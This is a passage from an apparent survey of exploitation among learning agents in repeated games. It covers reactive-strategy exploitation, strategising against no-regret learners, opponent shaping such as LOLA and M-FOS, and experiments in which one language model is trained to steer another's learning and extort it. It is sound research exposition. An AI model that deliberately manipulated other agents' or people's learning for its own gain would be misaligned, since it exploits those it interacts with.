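$G_A$ is A's net gain from cooperating a little more. An extra act of cooperation lowers A's payoff in that round by 2 if B cooperates and by 1 if B defects, which averages $1+y$. It also raises the probability that B cooperates in the next round by $r_B$. B's cooperation raises A's payoff by 3 if A cooperates in the same round and by 4 if A defects, which averages $4-x$.

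Learning can come to rest at mutual defection, which is stable if each player would answer cooperation with cooperation less than a quarter of the time. It can also come to rest at mutual cooperation, which is stable if each player would forgive a defection less than a third of the time. At the remaining resting points, both players cooperate some of the time and $G_A = G_B = 0$. This requires

$$r_A = \frac{1+x}{4-y}, \qquad r_B = \frac{1+y}{4-x},$$

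and the four probabilities are then

$$\begin{aligned} x_C &= x + (1-y)\,r_A, & x_D &= x - y\,r_A,\\ y_C &= y + (1-x)\,r_B, & y_D &= y - x\,r_B. \end{aligned}$$

Any pair of values for $x$ and $y$ gives a resting point as long as all four probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the resting points form a surface. The player that cooperates less earns more, except on the line where $x = y$, where both earn the same.

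### One resting point in detail

For $x = 0.25$ and $y = 0.65$, the formulas give $r_A = 1.25/3.35 = 0.373$ and $r_B = 1.65/3.75 = 0.44$, which determine the strategies.

| | Exploiter (A) | Exploited player (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates overall | 25% | 65% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 38% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other defected | 1% | 54% |
| Average payoff | 3.19 | 1.19 |

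This outcome is more lopsided than the earlier example, in which the players earned 3.11 and 1.44. The exploiter takes 92% of what the pair earn above mutual defection. The outcome is also close to the limit for this game. At the most exploitative stable point that Fujimoto and Kaneko found, the exploiter cooperates in a quarter of rounds and earns 3.25, while the exploited player cooperates in two thirds and earns 1.17.

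One can test the stability of the worked point by linearising the learning equations around it, which approximates them for small disturbances. The eigenvalues of the linearised system, which describe how these disturbances grow or shrink, are 0, 0 and $-0.139 \pm 0.676i$. The complex pair has a negative real part, so strategies pushed off the surface return to it in a spiral, with each turn a little over a quarter the size of the last. The two zeros correspond to movement along the surface.

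### Why neither side moves away

Stable points of this kind exist only if

$$T - R - P + S > 0.$$

Economists call a prisoner's dilemma with this property submodular. The standard game meets the condition because $5 - 3 - 1 + 0 = 1$. With the other payoffs fixed, the condition holds whenever R is below 4. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised R to 4.5 and ran the model from 10,000 evenly spaced starting points, every run ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

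The condition determines whether a player's payoff is at a maximum or a minimum at a resting point. If B's strategy is fixed and A varies its own rate of cooperation $x$, the second derivative of A's payoff with respect to $x$ is $-2r_B(T-R-P+S)$, where $r_B$ is positive at all these resting points. In a submodular game, A is therefore at a maximum, and moving in either direction lowers its payoff. If $T - R - P + S$ is negative, A is at a minimum, and after even the slightest disturbance it can raise its payoff by moving further away. The damping in the linearised equations is also proportional to $T - R - P + S$, so the spiral turns outward when this quantity is negative.

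Fujimoto and Kaneko explain the condition by rewriting it as $T - R > P - S$, which means that a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. The exploiter's partner cooperates often, so the exploiter gains an average of 1.65 a round by defecting rather than cooperating, before any retaliation. The exploited player would gain only 1.25, because its partner mostly defects. The exploiter is therefore more tempted to defect, and the exploited player gives up less by cooperating.

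Both players also punish defection, to different degrees. The exploiter cooperates 38% of the time after the exploited player cooperates and almost never after it defects, which makes cooperating just worthwhile for the exploited player. The exploited player is much more forgiving, but it still cooperates 44 percentage points less often after the exploiter defects than after it cooperates. If the exploiter defected any more, it would lose more from the exploited player's reduced cooperation than it gained by defecting.

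This exploitation does not depend on the players learning at different speeds, unlike the extortion of symbionts by slowly evolving hosts. When Fujimoto and Kaneko made one player learn up to 30 times faster than the other, the stable points stayed the same, although the path back to them after a disturbance could change.

### How a pair gets there

The outcome a pair reaches depends on their initial strategies, often in ways that are hard to predict. Fujimoto and Kaneko illustrate this with four runs in a game where R is 3.25. Player A always starts close to tit-for-tat, cooperating with probability 0.9 after B cooperates and 0.1 after B defects. B also starts with a 0.9 probability of cooperating after A cooperates, and only its initial probability of cooperating after A defects varies between runs.

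| B's initial chance of forgiving | What happens | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both players cooperate more and more | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.25 | Cooperation rises, then A begins to defect and B fails to punish it enough | A exploits B |
| 0.65 | A exploits B too heavily for the pattern to hold, and B punishes more until both do | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.70 | B's punishment overshoots, and A responds by cooperating even when B defects | B exploits A |

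In the run that starts at 0.25, exploitation begins with both players rewarding each other's cooperation. As A cooperates more, B becomes so forgiving that A can earn more by defecting. B then keeps cooperating because punishing A would lose the cooperation B still gets. Because each player's adjustment encourages the other's, the border between cooperation and exploitation is abrupt, and a small change in the starting strategies can move a pair from equal payoffs to very unequal ones.

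If B starts even more forgiving, the balance of punishment can swing back and forth several times before the players settle. The basins of attraction are therefore tangled, especially near the region that leads to mutual defection, where neighbouring starting points can differ in which player ends up exploiting the other. In games that are not submodular, the basins are simple. A pair that reaches cooperation from one starting point in such a game also reaches it from any starting point closer to tit-for-tat.

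The size of the basins depends on R, the reward for mutual cooperation. When R is 2.5, the lowest value Fujimoto and Kaneko considered, and both players start out reliably returning cooperation, almost any initial difference between them leads to some exploitation. As R rises, the basin of exploitation shrinks and more of these pairs reach cooperation. Once R exceeds 4, there are no stable exploitative states.

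The exploiter therefore need not have started with the better strategy. The player closer to tit-for-tat becomes the exploiter in one of the four runs and is exploited in another. An observer who knows only who gains in the final state can infer little about what either player did to bring it about.

### A player that remembers its own moves

As in the earlier example, the exploited player could do better by alternating between cooperation and defection, which would earn it 1.27 a round instead of 1.19.

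Alternation works because the exploiter reciprocates cooperation one round later. The exploited player cooperates in one round to prompt this, then defects in the next, when the exploiter is expected to reciprocate.

No strategy earns more against this exploiter than alternating between cooperation and defection, however much it remembers. The exploiter responds only to its partner's last move, so nothing earlier affects the partner's future payoffs. The best strategy must therefore be to always cooperate, always defect or alternate, which earn 1.14, 1.03 and 1.27 respectively. Alternating also reduces the exploiter's payoff from 3.19 to 2.80.

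The exploiter can gain from alternating too. Against the exploited player's fixed strategy, it would average 3.27 instead of 3.19, and its partner's payoff would rise from 1.19 to 1.97. Both players could gain by leaving the reactive strategies, so whether the state is stable depends on which strategies the players can represent. A learner that can take its own last move into account will find a change that raises its payoff and will leave the resting point.

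However, leaving the resting point does not necessarily end the exploitation, because the other player adapts in turn. In *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma game*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021) extended the model to players with full memory-one strategies and ran each match from 10,000 random starting points. Pairs of memory-one learners could still end up in lasting exploitation, but their strategies cycled indefinitely instead of settling, with one player earning more on average.

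In these cycles, the exploiter defects whenever its partner has just defected, and sometimes cooperates after defecting on a cooperator. The exploited player defects after its cooperation has gone unreturned. If its partner cooperates while it is defecting, it goes back to cooperating. After mutual defection, it sometimes tries cooperation again. Two probabilities keep changing:

- $a$, the exploiter's chance of cooperating after it has defected on a cooperator;
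- $b$, the exploited player's chance of cooperating after mutual defection.

In the standard game, the exploiter becomes more willing to make amends when $b$ is below 3/5 and less willing when $b$ is above it. The exploited player becomes more forgiving when $a$ is above 1/4 and less forgiving when $a$ is below it. The two probabilities therefore cycle around the point $a = 1/4$, $b = 3/5$, following equations of the same form as those for predator and prey populations. At the centre of the cycles, both players defect in 50% of rounds, only the exploiter defects in 40%, and only the exploited player defects in 10%, so they never both cooperate.

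The exploiter earns 2.5 at this centre and the exploited player earns 1, its security level. Both payoffs are lower than in the worked example with reactive players, so a richer set of strategies does not necessarily protect the exploited player. The cycles are also only weakly stable, because a disturbance shifts the pair onto a neighbouring cycle and nothing brings them back.

When a reactive player learned against a memory-one player, the reactive player sometimes exploited the memory-one player, but the memory-one player never exploited the reactive one. This happened even though a memory-one player can copy any reactive strategy and does better than a reactive learner when the opponent's strategy stays fixed. Fujimoto and Kaneko confirmed the advantage against a fixed opponent that cooperated 90% of the time after cooperation and 10% after defection. The reactive learner improved faster,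 but the memory-one learner ended up with the higher payoff.

The strategies in the cycles explain why the advantage disappears when both players learn. The exploited player responds differently to a defection depending on whether it has just cooperated or defected, so it must remember its own move. The exploiter does not need this memory, so a reactive player can be the exploiter but not the exploited player.

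Fujimoto and Kaneko interpret the result as extra information making a player more generous. They consider an exploiter that gains a memory of its own moves while its partner's strategy stays fixed. The exploiter learns to alternate, which helps its partner far more than itself. In the worked example, the partner's payoff rises to 1.97. If the exploited player gains the memory instead, this at first hurts the exploiter. Generosity from memory therefore does not fully explain the one-sided outcome, which also depends on the mutual learning that follows.

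They found the same tendency with strategies of intermediate complexity. They matched 15 classes of strategy, which differed in how much of the last round a player could distinguish. In only one case did a more complex class exploit a simpler one without being exploited in return. As in the original model, the four main classes produced no exploitation when the game was not submodular.

### Large populations with changing partners

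These results concern two players who meet only each other. In a large population, a learner that cannot tell its partners apart has to use the same strategy against all of them. In a single population of such learners, half the members might use the exploiter's strategy from the worked example and half the exploited player's.

When two exploiters meet, they hardly ever cooperate, and each earns 1.04. Either would gain by cooperating more, because it would lose 1.01 from an extra act of cooperation and gain 1.49 in return. When two exploited players meet, both cooperate in 96% of rounds and earn 2.96, and either would gain by cooperating less. When an exploiter meets an exploited player, neither has a reason to change, because their strategies are at rest against each other. Averaged over all partners, learning therefore makes the exploiters more cooperative and the exploited players less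 so, which means the lopsided state that holds a fixed pair in place is not a resting point in this population.

Simulations show that changing partners can greatly affect how well selfish learners do. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) studied 1,000 memory-one learners playing the standard game. They compared a version in which each learner kept the same partner throughout with one in which learners were randomly paired across the whole population before every learning step. Each encounter lasted 10,000 rounds on average, after which both players adjusted their strategies slightly in the direction that raised their own payoff against that partner.

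With fixed partners, the average payoff settled slightly above 1. With random partners, it fell at first and then climbed to 3. In the standard game, an average of 3 is possible only if everyone cooperates, so no learner was exploiting another. The same happened when learners tried small random changes and kept those that raised their payoff, instead of calculating the best direction. Random pairing worked reliably only in fairly large groups, and McAvoy and colleagues found no simple threshold for group size.

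The existence of stable exploitation in Fujimoto and Kaneko's model does not show that a typical pair of gradient learners will reach it. In McAvoy and colleagues' simulation of fixed pairs, most pairs ended up defecting, and a few reached full cooperation. A pair at the centre of the exploitative cycles averages 1.75 per player, so if many pairs had ended up in such cycles, the population average would probably have been well above 1. The learning rules in the two models are similar but not identical. McAvoy and colleagues' learners do not slow down as a probability approaches 0 or 1, and many of their strategies start near those extremes.

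Random encounters matter in a population, but so do differences in learning speed. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 reactive learners, each of which updated its strategy against the whole population at once. The learners ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same speed, but reached a generous form of tit-for-tat when their speeds varied widely around the same average. This strategy always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections.

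In both cases, the learners began by becoming less forgiving, and many also stopped returning cooperation. Slow learners changed little during this collapse. Some still reliably returned cooperation when forgiveness had almost vanished, which made it worthwhile for others to cooperate again. Variation in learning speed thus helped everyone here, whereas in the host–symbiont model a difference in speed between two species helped one exploit the other.

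Exploitation did appear in the mixed-speed population, but the other learners adapted in ways that reduced it. As average forgiveness approached one half, several very forgiving agents began to defect on cooperative partners. The rest of the population became less forgiving, which reduced the gain from defecting, and all but one of the defecting agents returned to reliable cooperation. The remaining agent's level of exploitation rose and fell in swings that gradually died out.

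Wolfe and Plotkin then disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, in 500 simulations for each learning regime. The populations with varied learning speeds always recovered reliable reciprocity, and those with uniform speeds never did. But with a little random noise in each update, a uniform population also reached something close to generous tit-for-tat, while an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended up defecting.

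However, this does not directly test whether Fujimoto and Kaneko's exploitative states survive in a population. Wolfe and Plotkin used a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up some payoff to give its partner a larger benefit, whatever the partner does. In this game $T - R - P + S$ is zero, so the pair model predicts no stable exploitation. McAvoy and colleagues' simulation is more informative on this point because it uses the standard payoffs.

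Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, extended the comparison between fixed and random partners to four kinds of social dilemma, including one in which repeated defection degrades the environment. Their agents learned by policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities in the direction that raises expected reward. Some used neural networks, and some estimated this direction from sampled play instead of calculating it exactly. Agents earned much higher average rewards with random partners than with fixed ones. A higher average does not rule out exploitation, since a few agents could still be doing well at others' expense.

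Earlier studies had found that random encounters led to widespread defection. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that this may be because those studies used a different learning method, one-shot games or too little training. They also stress the importance of varied starting behaviour, because agents that all start with similar strategies learn little more from meeting many partners than from meeting one.

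Much larger simulations have so far used only simpler games. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) simulated 200,000 randomly paired learners, including policy-gradient learners, in games such as hawk-dove. The agents played each partner only once per learning step and could not respond to earlier moves, so the rewards and punishments that hold an exploitative pair together could not arise. Bouteiller and colleagues left the repeated prisoner's dilemma for future work.

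All these simulations draw both partners from a single population. In the worked example, only meetings between players of the same kind created pressure to change. If exploiters and exploited players come from separate populations, those meetings don't happen, and the lopsided state remains a resting point even if partners change every round.

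## Agents trained to steer how others learn

The exploiter in Fujimoto and Kaneko's model is a naive learner, so it gains without planning to. An agent that takes its partner's learning into account can choose its moves partly to influence what the partner learns. It can gain far more against some common learning rules than against others.

### What a learner can lose to a planner

In the theory of these games, an optimiser plays the same game for $T$ rounds against a learner whose learning rule it knows. The optimiser's usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value $V$, the most it could earn per round by publicly committing to a mixture of actions and letting the learner choose its best reply. The learner's benchmark is regret, which here means how much less it earned than it would have by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks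 to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the optimiser does.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, showed that under mild conditions an optimiser can get an average payoff as close to $V$ as it likes against any no-regret learner. It plays a mixture very close to its Stackelberg mixture every round, and the learner learns the best reply. $V$ is never lower than the optimiser's payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher. An optimiser can therefore benefit from not adapting to a learner, as the slowly evolving hosts did.

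In some games the optimiser can earn more than $V$ by changing its play over time. The table gives a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the optimiser's payoff first in each cell.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Optimiser plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, and no fixed mixture makes this happen often enough for the optimiser to average more than 0. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimiser loses 2 a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. $V$ is therefore 0.

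Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

1. During the Top rounds, the total for Left climbs to 50, the total for Mid falls to −500 and the total for Right stays at 0. The learner plays Left.
2. Once the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round, so it stays ahead for only another 50 rounds.
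3. The learner then plays Right for the last 450 rounds. Mid is now the best reply, but it needs all 500 Bottom rounds to make up its earlier losses. The optimiser earns 2 in each of these rounds.

The optimiser averages 0.9 a round, although it could not have earned more than 0 by committing to a strategy. The learner earns 0 overall but has no regret, because playing Left throughout would have earned it −450 and playing Mid or Right throughout would have earned it 0.

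A learning rule is mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well behind the best total. Many standard no-regret rules are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, under which an action's probability grows exponentially with its total past payoff. A mean-based learner can keep choosing an action because of payoffs from conditions that no longer hold. The optimiser can exploit this because each of its actions also changes the learner's accumulated experience, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) points out. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) describes an earlier result by Braverman and colleagues, in which a seller facing a mean-based buyer can take the buyer's entire gain from trade by varying its terms over time. An ordinary monopolist could not take as much.

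### Why swap regret caps the loss

A stricter measure exposes the mistake. Swap regret is the most the learner could have gained in hindsight by replacing each action, wherever it played it, with some other action:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,u_L(a_t, \pi(b_t)) - u_L(a_t, b_t)\,\big].$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the optimiser's and learner's actions in round $t$, $u_L$ is the learner's payoff, and $\pi$ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. In the example, the learner would have gained 450 by replacing Right with Mid every time it played Right. It has no ordinary regret, but its swap regret is 0.45 a round.

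A no-swap-regret learner, whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero, limits the optimiser to an average of $V$ in the long run. For each action the learner played, that action must have been close to the best reply to the optimiser's average play in those rounds, since otherwise switching to another action would have earned the learner more. The optimiser therefore did no better in those rounds than it could have by committing to that average, which earns at most $V$. Hartline explains that such a learner avoids the trap by keeping a separate account for each action. When it starts playing Right, it begins a new account in which Mid is immediately ahead.

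This protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline shows that the optimiser's average is at most $V + Cr$, where $r$ is the learner's swap regret per round and $C$ depends on the game and can be very large. In one of his examples, if the learner loses only 0.01 by choosing the action that the optimiser prefers, then $C$ is 100, and a swap regret of 0.005 per round can let the optimiser average 0.5 even though $V$ is 0.

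Deng and colleagues proved that ordinary no-regret learning is enough to cap the optimiser at $V$ when the players' payoffs always add up to the same number or when the learner has only two actions. Small gains are still possible in these cases. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They found that an optimiser can often collect a surplus of order $\sqrt{T}$ even when random noise affects the learner's payoff estimates, though the surplus per round shrinks to zero.

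Guarantees against manipulation are weaker outside simple repeated games. Hartline notes that low swap regret is not enough when players have private information or when a single game involves several moves. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) considers learners with limited budgets, who must decide whether to spend now or save. No such learner can guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves, so its resistance to manipulation has to come from some other property of its learning rule.

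In the prisoner's dilemma, no-regret learners avoid extortion by giving up cooperation. Defecting always earns more against the same move, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must shrink to zero, whatever its partner does. A player who always cooperates with Extort-2, for example, earns 2.25 per round and has a regret of 1.75, because defecting against the same moves would have earned 4. But Extort-2 would have retaliated against defection, which regret does not take into account.

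### How shaping works

The methods above rely on mathematical knowledge of the learner's rule. In opponent shaping, researchers try to train an agent to influence how others learn. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced its best-known early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of two agents' strategies and $u_1$ and $u_2$ their expected payoffs. If agent 2 is a naive learner, it takes the step $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\partial u_2/\partial\theta_2$, where $\eta$ is its learning rate. LOLA has agent 1 consider its payoff after that step, $u_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. With one parameter each, agent 1 then moves in the direction

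$$\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial\theta_1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 u_2}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}.$$

The first term is ordinary naive learning. In the second, $\partial u_1/\partial\theta_2$ measures how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's strategy, and the last factor measures how much agent 1 can change the direction of agent 2's learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates more, and agent 2 has more reason to cooperate if agent 1 is more likely to return cooperation. The second term therefore pushes agent 1 towards reciprocity, a push that naive learners lack. When two LOLA agents learned together, tit-for-tat emerged.

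Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, list three weaknesses of LOLA. It assumes the agent knows its opponent's learning rule, it relies on second derivatives that are hard to estimate from sampled play, and it considers only the opponent's immediate update. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS; Lu et al., 2022) avoids these by treating the opponent's whole learning process as one long game. The agents play an episode, the opponent updates its strategy, and they play again. An outer agent chooses the strategy for each episode and learns from the total payoff across all of them. This agent doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule, because it can find out by trial and error what makes the opponent easier to profit from.

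M-FOS did better than LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues also reported that agents trained with M-FOS rediscovered zero-determinant extortion. A later method, SHAPER, simplified M-FOS by replacing its two levels with one recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes.

### One language model shaping another

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, calling the result ShapeLLM. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model that Google released in 2024, and had them play games by producing a single token for each move. One copy was a naive learner and the other a shaper, and training proceeded in trials:

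1. The two models play an episode of 20 rounds. Both see the rules and the moves from the previous round. The shaper also sees how often each outcome has occurred since the trial began.
2. After each episode, the naive learner updates its parameters to raise its payoff, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO.
3. The shaper updates its own parameters only after five episodes. It learns from its total payoff over the trial, which includes what it earned after each of the naive learner's updates.

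An action that lowers the shaper's payoff now can therefore still be worthwhile if it changes the naive learner's behavior in ways that raise the shaper's payoff in later episodes. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs with five random seeds and then had each pair play 100 more games. The prisoner's dilemma had the standard payoffs except that T was 4. In Chicken, players get 2 each if both swerve and −5 each if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1.

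The last two columns below are calculated from the payoffs for a single round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing it | Learner's security level | Shaper's $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 | 3 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 | 0 |

All three results are heavily one-sided, but only the one in Chicken is an equilibrium. There, the shaper goes straight and the naive learner swerves. The learner's payoff would fall from 1 to −5 if it also went straight, and the shaper's would fall from 3 to 2 if it swerved, so the equilibrium is strict. It leaves the learner at its security level and gives the shaper almost exactly its Stackelberg value. A better learning algorithm would not help the learner against a partner committed to going straight.

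Pairs of naive learners also reached unequal equilibria in Chicken, with one agent earning about 3 and the other about 1. Their averages are equal only because the higher earner varied from run to run. Shaping therefore determined which agent gained, but exploitation would have occurred without it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner earned far less than the 1 a round it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The difference between the two players' payoffs implies that the shaper defected on a cooperating partner in at least 96% of rounds. Extortion can't go this far against a partner that optimises. Even an unlimited extortion factor leaves a fully cooperative partner with 1 a round, which limits the extortioner to 3.67 in this game. The shaper earned more than that only because its partner failed to defect. The learner in matching pennies also earned much less than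 its security level, and any no-regret learner would have held the shaper to an average of about 0.

These two patterns can last only as long as the victim fails to find a better strategy available to it. The same kind of learner did learn to defect when it played another naive learner. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while and then slowly reduced it again. A plausible explanation is that by the time defection earned a higher reward than cooperation, the learner was defecting too rarely to discover this. Neither model was learning during the evaluation games, so those games don't test how long the pattern would survive further learning.

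The shaper also exploited learners that started out less cooperative. When Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the learner's initial probability of cooperating from about 0.75 to about 0.25, the shaper still earned at least 3.95 and the learner at most 0.07.

They also tested whether the shaper's extra information alone could explain its success. They gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes within each episode, and both still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the informed player at first seemed to benefit, earning 2.60 to its partner's 1.38. But when they changed the tokens that stood for the partner's moves, which changed its initial behaviour, the informed player earned only 1.00 and the partner 3.00.

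This shows that the extra information within an episode is not enough to give the shaper its advantage, but it doesn't show which feature of the shaper matters most. Unlike the informed naive learner, the shaper remembers earlier episodes, learns from payoffs over the whole trial and updates less often. In the prisoner's dilemma, its learning rate was also a tenth of the naive learner's. So some of its advantage could resemble the Red King effect, in which the slower side gains because the faster one adapts to it. An experiment that varied the speed of updating separately from the period over which the shaper learns from payoffs would help to settle this.

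Shaping can help both agents when cooperation is in the shaper's interest. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can get a smaller, safe payoff by hunting a hare alone. Pairs of naive learners averaged a payoff of 1.30 each, while a shaper and a naive learner averaged 3.96 each. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6, the naive learner's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

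All of this evidence comes from one small model playing two-action games with single-token moves. Agents that can negotiate in words may be easier or harder to shape. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tested a different approach with learning agents, shaping an opponent's beliefs instead of its parameters. This improved behaviour in some controlled games with mixed motives, but in richer games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on technical details such as the quality of the value estimates used in training.

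### When both agents can extort

A shaper can easily exploit a naive learner, but two agents that can shape each other may end up cooperating. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this happens because training against naive learners teaches agents to extort. When two such agents meet, each tries to make the other more cooperative, and both learn to cooperate more. In this account, training in a population that contains both naive learners and other shapers pushes agents toward both extortion and cooperation.

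*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could happen without designating some agents as shapers and others as naive learners. The agents were small recurrent networks that could adapt to a partner during a game by using the history of play, without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Their parameters also changed between games, so the same agents learned on two timescales. An agent could be exploitable because of how it adapted within a game, while learning more slowly, across games, to exploit others.

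The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy with randomly chosen probabilities, without being told which kind of partner it faced.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and with Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a model to predict the course of a game, uses it to simulate the consequences of each move, and shifts the agent's choices towards moves with better predicted payoffs. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds.

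They removed two features of the design in turn:

- **Unknown partners.** They told each agent either its partner's exact fixed strategy or that the partner was another learner. The learning agents ended up defecting on each other.
- **Varied partners.** They trained each agent only against one other learning agent. These agents also ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues conclude that agents cooperate because they have to work out who they are playing. An agent that already knows has no need to adapt during a game, so its partner has no adaptation to shape. However, in the PPI version of the second test, Weis and colleagues also replaced the original pretraining data, which came from games between random memory-one strategies. That test therefore can't separate the effect of training with varied partners from the effect of having seen them in pretraining.

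They then tested the proposed mechanism in stages. A PPI agent trained only against random memory-one strategies learned to find a good reply to a new strategy within a single game. When they froze this agent's parameters and trained a second PPI agent against it, the second agent learned to extort the first and took the larger share of the payoff. Finally, they trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during a game, and later parameter updates reinforced the change.

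In the second stage, the PPI newcomer earned about 0.9 a round, more than its victim but slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. In the A2C version, the newcomer earned about 1.25, which leaves its partner with at most 0.5. In both versions, the victim could adapt within a game but could not change how it adapted. Cooperation replaced extortion only when both agents could also learn on the slow timescale.

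The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Two A2C extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but on some of the five seeds they later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The A2C results also use the best settings from a separate search for each experiment, so they may overstate how easily cooperation emerges. All the experiments use one game with equal payoffs for both sides. Mutual pressure might work very differently in Chicken, where each agent gains most by convincing the other that it will go straight.

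### Equilibrium between learning rules

One can compare the two outcomes by treating the choice of learning rule as a move in a larger game. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in the early 2000s under the name learning equilibrium. Two learning rules are in equilibrium if neither side could raise its agent's payoff by switching rules while the other side kept its own. This requirement applies to whoever chooses the rules, and the agents themselves may still be learning.

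Suppose two owners each choose between the naive learner and the shaper from Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners earn 1 each, but an owner who switches to the shaper earns 3.96, so naive learning on both sides is not an equilibrium. A shaper exploiting a naive learner isn't an equilibrium either, because the naive learner's owner earns only 0.10 and could earn more by switching to another rule, such as a program that always defects.

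Garcia Segura and colleagues trained shapers only against naive learners, so their results don't show what two shapers would earn against each other if the second owner also chose one. Each would earn close to 3 if they behaved like Weis and colleagues' agents, or 1 if they defected. Both payoffs are better than 0.10, so in either case it is an equilibrium for both owners to choose shapers when the choice is between these two rules. One-sided exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the victim's owner being unable or unwilling to change its learning rule.

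Chicken may be different. A naive learner earns 1.01 against a shaper. If two shapers would both go straight, each would earn −5, so the naive learner's owner would do better to keep it. Pairing a shaper with a naive learner would then be an equilibrium between learning rules, and exploitation would persist even if both owners understood the situation. If two shapers would instead both swerve or take turns, each would average 2, and the naive learner's owner would switch to a shaper. No experiment described here has measured how two shapers play Chicken against each other.

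Weis and colleagues define another kind of equilibrium for their PPI agents. In a predictive equilibrium, each agent uses its model to choose its moves, and no other model it could have learned would better predict the games that result. They prove that certain versions of this equilibrium exist under standard mathematical assumptions, but not that agents will reach one or that its payoffs will be equal or high. Accurate predictions are compatible with exploitation, since a victim may correctly predict its partner's moves and still have no better reply.

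A no-swap-regret rule protects an owner from some of these outcomes. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) notes that no other rule does better in the long run against every possible optimiser. But another rule can do better against a particular optimiser. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two no-swap-regret learners end up defecting and earn 1 each. If an owner instead commits to tit-for-tat, a partner who plans ahead has a reason to cooperate, and both earn 3. In Chicken, a no-swap-regret learner still swerves when an optimiser commits to going straight.

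The same features that made Weis and colleagues' agents easy to extort also allowed them to reach cooperation. To avoid extortion and still cooperate, an agent needs to consider how its partner would respond if the agent changed its behaviour, which ordinary regret doesn't measure. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) takes this approach with an agent that learns only from its own reward but models how its actions affect the other player's behaviour.

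An owner may also have to choose a learning rule without knowing which partners the agent will face. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) studies which learning algorithm a player should commit to when it knows only the probabilities of different opponents' payoffs. It cites cases in which committing to a strategy in a single round gives the learner a higher expected payoff than any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. An owner who can credibly commit first may therefore do better than one who chooses at the same time as the other side, even with access to the same algorithms.

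## Group labels, bargaining conventions and dominance ranks

In Chicken, a partner committed to going straight can hold even a good learner to its security level. One group of agents can do the same to another without planning, even when both groups have the same ability and learning rule. The agents only need to see which group a partner belongs to.

### An unequal convention that nobody gains by leaving

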